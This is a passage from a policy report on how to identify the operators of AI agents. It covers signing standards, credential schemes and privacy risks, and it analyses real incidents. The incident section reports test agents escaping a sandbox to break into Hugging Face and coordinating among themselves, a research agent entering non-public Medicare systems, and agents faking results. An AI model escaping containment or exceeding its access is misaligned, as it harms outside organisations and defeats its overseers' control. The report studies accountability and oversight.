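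The Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) is an attempt to standardize such credentials. Vouched, which sells identity verification, donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, in March 2026. According to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, it gives agents decentralized identifiers, which their holders can prove they control without relying on a central company. It records permissions as signed credentials with explicit limits. Organizations can check these credentials without a prior arrangement between them.

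KYA-OS has three levels. Level 1 uses existing login tokens so companies can adopt it quickly. Level 2 adds full checks on decentralized identifiers, credentials for delegation and a way to revoke them. Level 3 adds permanent audit records and management of an agent's identity over its lifetime. A website needs to know an agent's level because an agent at Level 1 may have no permission that Ana could revoke. As the foundation describes them, none of the levels includes a business check on the operator. The early demonstrations went further than the operator proposal would, because they verified the human buyer's identity.

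Card payments may be the easiest place to use delegation. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay cover purchases by agents. Loosemore describes early payment schemes in general as combining a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record. For Ana, this might mean a payment credential that works only for one van and only up to 600 dollars. As with an ordinary card payment, the removal firm would not need her name, and her bank could cancel the credential if she changed her mind.

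A card network is also well placed to check operators, because it can refuse those it distrusts. But its approval mainly concerns payments, so it wouldn't guarantee that Harbour Desk answers complaints about nuisance enquiries. Loosemore doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints, where there may be no bank to vouch for the person and no payment to cap.

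The systems differ most in what someone has checked about the operator.

| System | Check on the operator | What the counterparty sees | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Message Signatures | It holds a private key | A valid signature, from a key the site must already know | The site stops accepting the key |
| Web Bot Auth | Its web address publishes the key | The address and any card the operator wrote | The operator deletes the key |
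| Singh's registry, highest level | It holds the key and a registry has verified its legal identity | An address in the registry, possibly under a pseudonym | The operator or the registry removes the key |
| KYA-OS, Level 2 | It controls a decentralized identifier | The identifier and the agent's permissions | Someone revokes the credential |
| Card network schemes | The network's own admission rules | A signed instruction and a restricted means of payment | The bank cancels the means of payment |

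Other standards may fill some of the gaps. In February 2026, Pauly (2026) asked another IETF group whether to adopt a proposal that offers several ways to supply a signer's key, including certificates, delegation tokens and keys without names. In May, the IETF was revising the charter of the group behind OAuth, which lets people give one app limited access to their account with another. The revision provided for extensions to authorize agents that act for users (IETF, *Web Authorization Protocol*, 2026).

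### How far signing has spread

Staufer and colleagues found that one of 30 agents signed its requests at the end of 2025. An undated explainer, *web-bot-auth*, reports that OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent and that Google is experimenting with signatures. It adds that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel already check signatures. These companies handle traffic for many websites, so a small removal firm could get the checks from its hosting company without writing any software.

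The working group planned to submit the standard's main specifications for approval in April 2026, but Meunier and Major's document was still a working draft on 1 September. Singh found that at least one major checking service accepted only an older format for the field that names the operator's domain, so an operator that followed the current draft exactly would have failed that service's check.

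Figures for the growth of agents are easier to find, but they don't measure signing. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that AI-driven traffic to US retail sites rose 805 percent in the year to Black Friday 2025, a figure taken from an article by the head of Socure, which sells identity checks. Loosemore reports that visits to US shops from links in AI services rose 4,700 percent in the year to July 2025, from a tiny base. Most of those visitors were people doing research, not agents buying things. PYMNTS concluded in June 2026 that the means to verify an agent and its permissions did not yet exist at scale.

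Some websites are restricting agents without waiting for signatures. According to the vendor TinyFish, one network company sorts automated traffic by its behavior and planned to block agents by default, from 15 September, on pages with advertisements at newly added domains. A signature would identify who sent a request but not the agent's purpose, because the working group decided not to define a vocabulary of purposes.

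The working group is also considering an alternative to naming operators. The agenda for its July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to Meunier and Major's protocol and a proposal for anonymous bot authentication. If websites widely accepted anonymous agents, operators would have less reason to give their names.

### Agents inside the user's own browser

Even if every checking service agreed on a format, many agents would give them nothing to check. Some agents run on the operator's computers, where the operator can sign each request. Others work inside the user's browser or phone apps and, as Loosemore warned, may look just like the customer to a website.

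When Sarah's assistant redeems her miles from inside her browser, the airline sees Sarah's account but nothing about the company that runs the assistant, which is the reverse of what the operator proposal intends.

Meunier and Major argue that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a machine, a person or someone trying to hide, since most requests don't carry one. The working group decided not to develop ways to detect bots that don't identify themselves. Behavioural analysis may sometimes suggest that an agent is in control, but Loosemore points out that it can't reliably establish whether the customer gave the agent permission.

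Browser agents can technically sign their requests. Meunier and Major list software that adds signatures from a Chrome extension. Users could copy a private key stored on their computers, but the extension could instead ask the operator's server to sign each request. The greater obstacle is that signing may not benefit the operator. If websites already accept its agent as an ordinary customer, signing gives them an easy way to block it. Loosemore's rule for agents that declare themselves is "No signature, no entry", which makes sense for a separate agent channel. But operators who find that channel too strict can send their agents through the customer's browser instead. To get operators to sign, websites would have to offer something in return, such as fewer interruptions or a higher limit on requests.

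Loosemore argues that services should limit risky actions whoever asks for them. A service can cap spending, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual, send a receipt and provide a way to undo mistakes. It should treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a person took the action.

These limits can work well without a signature. Suppose the removal firm sends a text message to confirm each booking and allows two unconfirmed bookings per telephone number. The faulty assistant that submitted 9,000 copies of one request would get two through, and the 60 genuine customers would be unaffected. Someone deliberately sending 9,000 bogus requests would need 4,500 telephone numbers. The airline could also ask Sarah to approve any redemption above 20,000 miles, which would have prevented the loss of 120,000 miles.

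A confirmation works only if the agent can't give it itself. Some agents use the permissions of the phone's operating system, so an agent that can read text messages might confirm its own booking. A fingerprint check or a separate device would be safer, but each extra step removes some of the convenience that led Sarah to use an assistant. Services therefore have to reserve the strictest checks for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

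Limits on actions also don't replace the operator's name. They would protect the removal firm from the flood, but the firm would not know which company to tell about the fault, and the same assistant might flood other firms. The limits may also require more information about customers than a signed request does. Under the text-message rule, everyone who wants a van has to give a working telephone number, including people who would otherwise have let Harbour Desk make the first enquiry.

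## Tracing real incidents

Ana, Sarah and the flooded booking form are invented, so they can illustrate how an operator's name might help but not how often it would. The gaps between dates in real incidents show where investigators lost time. After an AI system causes harm, someone has to notice, work out which organization was running the system, and either contact that organization or hear from it. Sometimes they also have to find a person.

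The table follows four incidents through these steps. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI's own agents got into other organizations' computers during internal training and tests. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for a group of spies who used its Claude models. The New Hampshire case is older and involved a recorded message in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice, with no agent. But investigators traced it to one person.

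| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | GTG-1002 | New Hampshire calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 9–13 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 | September 2025 | 21 January 2024 |
| Detection | By the victim, before 16 July | By the operator, no later than 12 August | By the model provider, mid-September | By the people called, at once |
| Operator identified | 20 July | No later than 12 August | November 2025, as a state-backed group | 6 February, as a calling company |
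| Operator informed | 20 July | It found out for itself | The operator was the attacker | By 6 February |
| Victim informed of the source | 20 July | 10 September | Within about ten days of detection | 6 February |
| Person identified | No end user | No end user | Nobody named | Late February |

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment it intended to keep off the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents escaped the environment on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which starts on 9 July and covers about 17,600 actions. OpenAI supplied the models and ran them, so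 it was both model provider and operator, and there was no end user.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, that it did not know which model was behind it, and that it had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data.

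On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. Staff first saw a connection with Hugging Face the next day, when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them, and its investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) publicly said it was responsible on 21 July.

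The dates of OpenAI's response come mostly from OpenAI. The company commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices to understand what the agents did, not how quickly the company reacted.

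The operator proposal would probably not have put OpenAI's name on the agents' requests, because it covers agents that act on outside systems and OpenAI did not intend these agents to reach any. Signing all outgoing traffic as a precaution would probably not have helped either, since the agents had escaped the controls where the signing would most likely have happened. They were also using credentials that belonged to Hugging Face's users, and some of their work went through an application that a customer hosted on Modal, a cloud company (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). An investigator who trusted the most visible name might have contacted a company that was not responsible.

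If the requests had carried OpenAI's verified name, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the break-in. The call would have done little for Hugging Face, which by OpenAI's account stopped the activity without help. It would have mattered more inside OpenAI, where agents were still gaining access to more internal systems on 19 July and the tests stopped only after an alert that day. A call on 14 July might have stopped them five days sooner.

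OpenAI also missed chances to act that were unrelated to identification. On 27 June, a tool flagged suspicious activity in its research systems. Staff connected the activity to a test, and those on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and fixed several weaknesses. It resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

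In June and early July OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, so a name that only outsiders can see would have made no difference. But the managers responsible for responding to incidents didn't grasp that the agents were passing messages to one another, or what this meant. The named internal owner discussed earlier might have helped, because someone with authority over the test would have had to decide whether to continue it.

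### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's Medicare health insurance, publishes statistics through an online portal. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI model that was researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of the portal. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

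Services Australia did not notice the breach, and OpenAI discovered it only when the Hugging Face break-in led it to search its older tests and training runs for other victims. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, by Australia's professional body for computing, ACS, follows the case through almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at the agency's public address for reporting security problems. Staff read the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

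The delay therefore has three parts. For up to 55 days, nobody knew about the access. For at least 29 more, OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia. The agency then took five days to read the message, check it and act. The first two parts add up to the 84 days that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*.

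Unlike the agents in the Hugging Face case, this one had a legitimate reason to visit outside websites, so the operator proposal would have applied to it. If OpenAI had signed the agent's requests, Services Australia would have had OpenAI's name in its logs on 18 June. Nobody was looking at those logs for an intruder, so the name alone would not have shortened the 55 days.

A better opportunity to alert OpenAI came earlier, when the same agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, before turning to the Medicare portal. A website that refuses a signed request can identify the agent's operator, so its software could automatically report the refusal to the operator's complaints address. OpenAI might then have heard about the agent in June. This would have required the institute to have such software and somebody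 at OpenAI to read the reports. It is doubtful that anyone would have read them, given how OpenAI responded to its own alerts that month. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's agents collected some of the institute's statistics through other companies' browsing and download services, so those requests would have carried the wrong name.

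Operator identification could not have shortened the 29 days, since OpenAI knew whose agent it was and which agency it had to tell. On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models and left this case out. Tom's Hardware suggests that the reason was OpenAI's "Slow Track" for incidents that affect other organizations. Some Australian officials also wanted to control the timing, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. But that was after the agency had learned of the incident, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI took a month to email the agency. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, concedes that the company should have handled its response better.

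What happened at one of the other sites suggests why an operator should report before its own review is complete. OpenAI's agents had also used an exposed access key to query the reporting system of a health information agency in the state of Victoria. OpenAI could not determine alone how much of this the agency permitted, however long its review took, because that depended on the agency's access policies.

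A deadline would address slow reporting by operators. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a government review's recommendation that Australia "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". On 10 November the government accepted this and the review's 17 other recommendations, but did not publish the findings behind them. Companies that report in time should receive some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the government has not said how long they will have. For now, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

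A verified name could have helped with the last five days. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. If staff could have verified that a message came from OpenAI, they might have read it first and perhaps saved a day. The proposal requires operators to have a complaints address, but they would also need a monitored contact at every organization their agents might harm. Most small firms don't have such a contact.

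Knowing the operator also doesn't guarantee an accurate account of the incident. OpenAI wrote in its 10 September email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to IT-Online's summary, OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia was right to search its own logs instead of trusting the email. A smaller victim with poor logs would have had to rely on the operator's account.

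Identification did not lead to legal consequences either. Head Topics reports that the agent had broken no current Australian law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct.

### Tests that two companies share

OpenAI ran its own tests, so once it recognized the agents as its own, it was clear that OpenAI should answer for them. Models from Meta and Google also entered other companies' systems during tests with Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, but it is unclear who the operator was in that case.

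The definition of an operator does not settle which party is the operator in a shared test. The testing firm may write the tasks and control the network while the AI company hosts the model and keeps records of its output. Neither runs the agent under its own name, because neither expects anyone outside the test to encounter it.

If the testing firm controls the network, it is the better first contact because it can cut the agent off within minutes. If the AI company hosts everything, it is the better first contact. A victim should not have to work out which arrangement applies, so the contract for the test could name one company to receive complaints and require the other to hand over its records. Otherwise, each company might reasonably expect the other to notify the victim, and the victim would hear from neither.

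The operator proposal would help here even before anything went wrong. If every test environment needed a verified operator on record, the two companies would have to choose one before they started. They could keep that record in a register, so it would still be useful if the agent escaped without signing anything. But a victim would need a clue leading to the test, such as the server name that Hugging Face found.

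### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected a spying campaign in mid-September. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities, though it is the only source for these dates.

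In this report's terms, the group was the operator as well as the user, because it configured the agents and ran them through its own software for its own purposes. People usually describe the case as one with a known provider and an unknown user. Under the proposal, the spies themselves would have been expected to verify their identity and sign their requests. They would have had no reason to sign, and their targets could not have refused all unsigned traffic without shutting out most ordinary visitors.

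A business check on Anthropic's customers would have been a small obstacle. With a state's resources, the group could easily have used a front company like Brindle, whose documents were all genuine, or taken over a real customer's account.

Suppose instead that Anthropic's software had added Anthropic's name and an instance reference to every connection, and that the group could not remove them. A target that noticed the intrusion could then have told Anthropic which session was responsible. This would have helped if a target had noticed before mid-September. Targets that noticed nothing would still have had only Anthropic's monitoring to protect them.

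That monitoring worked because the group did so much of its work through Anthropic. The group had given the model small, innocent-looking tasks, the split-task problem described earlier, but sent them all to the same company. If it had spread them over four providers, each would have had less evidence. The case is a good argument for requiring model providers to monitor use, whoever the accountability anchor is, because a hostile operator will not investigate itself.

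Anthropic named a group and a country but no individual. This is normal for an espionage case, and it did not stop Anthropic from closing the accounts. But it means nobody has paid for the damage, and a victim seeking compensation would realistically have nobody to sue.

### The New Hampshire robocalls, January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that seemed to come from Joe Biden and urged them to save their votes for November. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with them. Recipients complained at once, and the state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day.

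A telephone call passes through several companies, and each one normally records which company handed it the call. Investigators followed those records back to Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls onto the network, and then to its customer, Life Corporation, a Texas company. The attorney general named Life Corporation on 6 February, 16 days after the calls. Identifying the person behind them took longer. On 23 February NBC News reported a magician's claim that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him to make the recording. Kramer then admitted commissioning the calls.

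The calls also carried digital signatures. Under American rules against caller-ID fraud, the telephone company that originates a call signs it and states how confident it is that the caller may use the number displayed. Lingo gave these calls the highest rating. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, found that Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance without checking it. Lingo agreed to pay one million dollars and to check its customers more carefully.

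The signature was valid but the identity attached to it was wrong, as can happen with web signatures. The signature probably made the calls look more trustworthy than unsigned ones. The trace still succeeded because the companies had kept records and handed them over.

Life Corporation was an established business and would have passed a business check. If each call had displayed its verified name, investigators could have skipped most of those 16 days. But voters would already have heard the message, with the primary only two days away. The name would have been more useful during the calls, because telephone companies could have blocked the rest of them as soon as the first complaints arrived. Investigators would still have needed Life Corporation's customer records or a witness to find Kramer.

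Finding him also did not settle what he was legally responsible for. The Commission fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state criminal charges.

### Four causes of delay

Investigators lost time in these incidents for different reasons, and an operator's name is a remedy for only some of them.

The longest delay was in noticing the incidents. The Medicare access went unnoticed for up to 55 days, and Hugging Face appears to have missed the start of its break-in because the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day. When nobody is looking, an operator's name helps only by making automatic reports possible, because a website's software must know where to send them.

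Identifying the operator is a direct remedy when a victim has noticed the harm but doesn't know whom to call. Hugging Face was in this position from the day it noticed until 20 July, and New Hampshire was in it for 16 days. In both cases the identifying information already existed, in a server name and in telephone companies' records, and a verified name would have spared people from having to piece it together. Identification works best for malfunctions, where the operator wants to hear about the problem. Hugging Face's attacker turned out to be a company willing to help, but a criminal operator would have ignored the call.

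Missing records did not cause much of the delay in any of the four incidents, but this is weak evidence about operators in general. OpenAI could search billions of past runs, and telephone companies keep call records for billing. A smaller company might keep much less. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, by August it would have had none left connecting it to the Medicare portal. Keeping them for six months, as the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems, would have been enough.

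Services Australia, the victim, lost at least 29 days because it was told late. Knowing the operator's name helps in such a case only if the victim has already noticed something and can ask the operator about it. Otherwise the remedy is a reporting deadline with a penalty, as Australia plans. The deadline should run from the day the operator first suspects harm to an outsider, because if it ran from the end of the operator's review, the operator could delay reporting by prolonging the review.

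These incidents became public because someone detected them, so they understate how often incidents go unnoticed. OpenAI searched its earlier runs only after Hugging Face discovered that it had been broken into, and without that search the Medicare access might still be unknown. METR has counted 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many of these would not have harmed an outsider, so the figure does not measure how often victims need to trace an agent, but it suggests that the Hugging Face case was not a freak accident.

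### How often a trace would succeed

No one has measured how often an identified agent's harmful action can be traced to its user, but a rough calculation illustrates which steps matter. It starts with 1,000 harmful actions by agents that people use through an operator, as Ana uses Harbour Desk's agent. The percentages are fairly optimistic assumptions.

| For a trace to succeed | Assumed share | Actions left |
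|---|---|---|
| The action carries an operator's signature | 90% of all actions | 900 |
| The signature leads to the right operator | 95% of those | 855 |
| That operator has adequate logs | 80% of those | 684 |
| It cooperates | 90% of those | about 616 |

About 62 percent of the actions could therefore be traced to a user, even though every share is at least 80 percent. A "user" here is an account, which could be in a false name.

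Missing logs account for the largest loss, 171 actions. Perfect verification would raise the share of harmful actions that could be traced from 62 to only 65 percent, while raising the share of operators with adequate logs from 80 to 95 percent would bring it to 73. On these figures, a regulator with a limited budget would do better to enforce record-keeping than to make business checks stricter. Signing, which is still rare, affects the result even more. If operators signed only 10 percent of harmful actions, about 7 percent could be traced, however good their logs were.

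Multiplying the shares is correct if each one covers only the actions that passed the previous step, as in the table. In practice, researchers would probably measure signing, verification, logging and cooperation separately across all operators. Failures are likely to be correlated, since an operator that forgets to sign its requests is probably also careless about its logs. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 80 percent of actions could be traced, because the 20 percent with poor logs would include all the other failures. If they never overlapped, 55 percent could be traced.

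Correlation can therefore raise the average while one group of operators does much worse. Suppose that half of all operators are careful. They all sign, lead to the right company and cooperate, and 95 percent of them have adequate logs. Of the careless half, 80 percent sign, 90 percent lead to the right company, 65 percent have adequate logs and 80 percent cooperate. The averages across both halves are the same as in the table. If harmful actions were spread evenly across operators, 66 percent could be traced, slightly more than before, but the share would be 95 percent for the careful half and only 37 percent for the careless half.

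Harm is unlikely to be spread evenly across operators. If nine in ten harmful actions came through careless operators, only about 43 percent could be traced. People who plan to misuse an agent would also look for the operators that keep the fewest records, which would lower the figure further. A survey that found 90 percent of operators signing and 80 percent keeping good logs could therefore be accurate and still badly mislead readers about how many harmful actions could be traced.

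## What end users still reveal

Records that help investigators trace a harmful action also cover many more people who did nothing wrong. Under the operator proposal, counterparties would not learn these people's names by default. How much that protects Ana depends on who is looking, because a clinic, a data broker, a thief and a prosecutor would each start with different information.

### What one clinic can work out

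Suppose Ana asks her assistant to find out whether a sexual health clinic has evening appointments. The clinic's website receives a signed request with Harbour Desk's name on it and nothing about her. If she had emailed the clinic herself, it would have her email address, so using the assistant gives her some privacy.

The clinic learns from the operator's name only that the enquirer is one of 40,000 subscribers. Privacy researchers measure this uncertainty in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the group of people the enquirer could be, so identifying one person among N takes log₂ N bits, or about 15.3 bits for 40,000 subscribers.

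The clinic has other clues, though. Most people ask about clinics near their homes, and the clinic knows when the request arrived. Suppose one subscriber in 200 lives nearby, and 6 percent of those were using the assistant in that hour.

| What the clinic knows | People who fit | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is Harbour Desk | 40,000 | 15.3 |
| The enquirer also lives nearby | 200 | 7.6 |
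| The enquirer was also active in that hour | 12 | 3.6 |
| The operator is a bookkeeper with 20 clients | 20 | 4.3 |
| The operator is a one-person firm using its own agent | 1 | 0 |

The clinic has no list of Harbour Desk's subscribers, so it can't look up the 12. But a receptionist in a small town may have a good idea who they are, and measuring her uncertainty in bits can make her guess look worse than it is. If she correctly thinks that one of the 12 is as likely to have written as the other 11 together, she still has 2.7 bits of uncertainty, but she will be right half the time if she guesses that person.

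The last two rows are more worrying. The bookkeeper's clients start with less protection than Ana has after the clinic works out her town. A freelance translator who sends enquiries through her own firm's agent has no protection, because the firm's verified name identifies her.

The operator's name can also help identify a user to someone who already has a short list of candidates. Suppose a nurse uses Harbour Desk's assistant to send a newspaper an anonymous tip about her hospital, and the newspaper mentions where the message came from. The hospital already knows that only its 300 employees could have written the tip. If one person in 1,500 subscribes to Harbour Desk, the other 299 employees probably include no subscribers (the expected number is 0.2). A hospital that can find out which employees use the assistant, perhaps from traffic on its own network, has probably found the nurse, even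 though she is one of 40,000 subscribers.

The proposal protects users' privacy much better when they make enquiries than when they make transactions. When Ana books an appointment, the clinic will ask for her name anyway. As He and colleagues point out, if an agent books appointments for one household, its requests reveal whom it works for, and no identity system can prevent that.

### A number that works like a cookie

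Now suppose Harbour Desk adds an instance number to each request, which helps a website stop one faulty copy without blocking everyone. Ana runs her whole move through one long session, numbered 7f3c. Over six weeks the assistant contacts the removal firm, the clinic, a primary school and a divorce solicitor, and all four receive 7f3c.

Chan and colleagues compare this with cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognize a browser on many websites. If the four organizations sell their records to the same data broker, the broker can combine them. The removal firm has Ana's name and address because it needed them for the van, so the broker can attach her name to the records from the clinic, the school and the solicitor.

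The broker may not need the removal firm to identify Ana. Suppose each of four unrelated facts is true of one Harbour Desk subscriber in 20. All four would then be true of one in 160,000. Harbour Desk has only 40,000 subscribers, so on average 0.25 other subscribers would match, and Ana would usually be the only one. Without the number, the broker would have four enquiries from Harbour Desk and no good way to tell that they came from the same subscriber.

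How long Ana can be followed depends on how long the number lasts. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that an instance should keep its number when a user closes it and later reloads it, because its past incidents may help to explain its behaviour. That makes sense for safety, but an assistant that remembers its user for a year would then keep the same number all that time. Showing counterparties the links between an agent and its sub-agents would also let a broker follow Ana, even if every sub-agent had a fresh number.

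Tracking also makes it easier to treat people differently. Chan and colleagues warn that advertisers or political campaigns could target a long-lived instance to change what it recommends to its user. They also worry that services will rank users by information attached to IDs. A shop might notice that instances with a certain history ask for more refunds and start refusing refunds to their users, even though the history is unrelated to the refunds and the users may not know their assistants have IDs.

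### Harbour Desk's own copy

Harbour Desk can read the enquiry to the clinic and knows which account sent it, so it doesn't need any of these inferences. The strongest privacy objection to the operator proposal is that it moves surveillance from the counterparties to the operator instead of removing it.

SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* points out that if one platform knows the user, the agent, every action and every counterparty, it can easily establish who was responsible for something, but it also acquires a valuable record of its customers' lives. Governments will want to see that record. SpruceID thinks attaching the user's identity to every request would be no better, because every service along the way could then track the user. SpruceID sells digital identity technology and wants people to hold their own credentials, but its objection applies whether or not they use its products.

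Harbour Desk would have this information anyway, since it needs an account to bill Ana and needs her request to carry it out. But the proposal may also require it to keep records that it would otherwise have deleted, and the reference on each outgoing request gives outsiders something precise to ask about.

The operator's staff and contractors may read the records too. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has ruled on that allegation. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that Anthropic's software flagged a Florida woman's conversations with Claude for staff review, the company then contacted the police, and prosecutors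 charged her in October. Such reviews may prevent serious harm, but they mean that the operator actively observes users as well as storing their records.

A whistleblower is most exposed when the operator is her own employer. An organization that runs an agent for its staff counts as an operator, so if a nurse contacts a regulator through her hospital's assistant, her complaint stays in the hospital's records. The hospital can then look up her name, even though the regulator doesn't learn it.

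Operators may also owe their users less confidentiality than users expect. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a January 2026 ruling against a woman who said OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in ChatGPT. The federal court in California found that the ideas could not be trade secrets because she had voluntarily shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them secret. The ruling doesn't bind other courts and didn't cover business accounts with confidentiality terms. Marlow Lettings could negotiate such terms with Harbour Desk, but Ana probably couldn't get them for herself.

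Records can pass to a new owner without anyone breaking a rule. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the buyer acquired its customers' data along with other assets. If an assistant company failed, its archive of subscribers' requests might be its most valuable asset.

A thief who copied the database would get the same archive without paying. Suppose each of Harbour Desk's 40,000 subscribers has five conversations a week. The thief would get about 860,000 conversations if the company keeps them for 30 days, and 5.2 million if it keeps them for six months. He would also get the account names, so he could identify Ana, whom the clinic could not pick out among the subscribers.

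South Korea's experience shows the risk of collecting identities before they are needed. From 2007 it required large websites to verify the identities of people who posted on them. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from a single company. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, noting that illegal posts had not clearly decreased.

### Courts and police

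Most known legal demands for AI conversations start with a suspect and seek what that person typed. Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts* reports that the Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 American civil and criminal cases over two years. The true number may be much higher, because lawyers don't present everything they collect. In a Missouri case about 17 damaged cars, the suspect let the police search his phone, where they found that he had asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell he had done it. He pleaded guilty. The police did not need OpenAI's records for this, so a strict retention rule at the company would not have helped him.

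Calling the conversation legal advice may not protect it either. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that documents a defendant had made with Claude were not privileged, even though he later gave them to his lawyer. According to Mondaq, one reason was that the service's privacy policy allowed it to collect and use what he typed.

Governments also ask the companies directly for user data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations and handed over data in 62 of them, covering 84 accounts, according to Digital Trends. That is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it is a poor guide to what agent operators would face, because the operator proposal would make a different type of request easier. An investigator could start with an email or a booking and ask which user was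 behind it, instead of starting with a person and asking for her conversations.

In the United States, that second request may be much easier. Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators generally need a judge's warrant to get the contents of messages from a provider, but they can get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, which usually requires no judge's approval. Courts have not settled how the Act applies to AI assistants. If it covers Harbour Desk, the police could take the reference from the clinic's records and learn Ana's name without a warrant. A lawyer told TechRadar that Britain has no rules specific to AI conversations, so general law on investigations and data protection applies.

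A government could also ask for every user who did a particular thing. A prosecutor in a place that punishes certain medical treatments might demand a list of all accounts whose agents contacted a particular clinic in March. Police have made similar demands of search engines. After a fatal arson in Denver in 2020, they used a warrant to learn from Google which users had searched for the address of the house. Chan and colleagues warn that an overreaching government could force a company to reveal the users behind particular AI systems. Harbour Desk could comply in minutes if its logs are organized by destination.

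A policy of deleting records protects users only until a court overrides it. In May 2025, the court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, and the order lasted until September. In November, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

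Civil-liberties lawyers argue that harm can occur even if nobody ever demands a user's identity. A nurse who thinks the hospital might obtain her name may decide not to write to the newspaper. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. It regarded anonymity as protection for people with unpopular views. The operator proposal keeps users anonymous to the people their agents contact, but users still have to trust the operator with their identity.

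### Keeping less, and making unmasking harder

Supporters can answer much of this objection by proposing limits on what data operators keep and who can access it. The simplest limit is short retention, but it conflicts with tracing. A 30-day limit would have kept OpenAI itself from discovering the Medicare breach.

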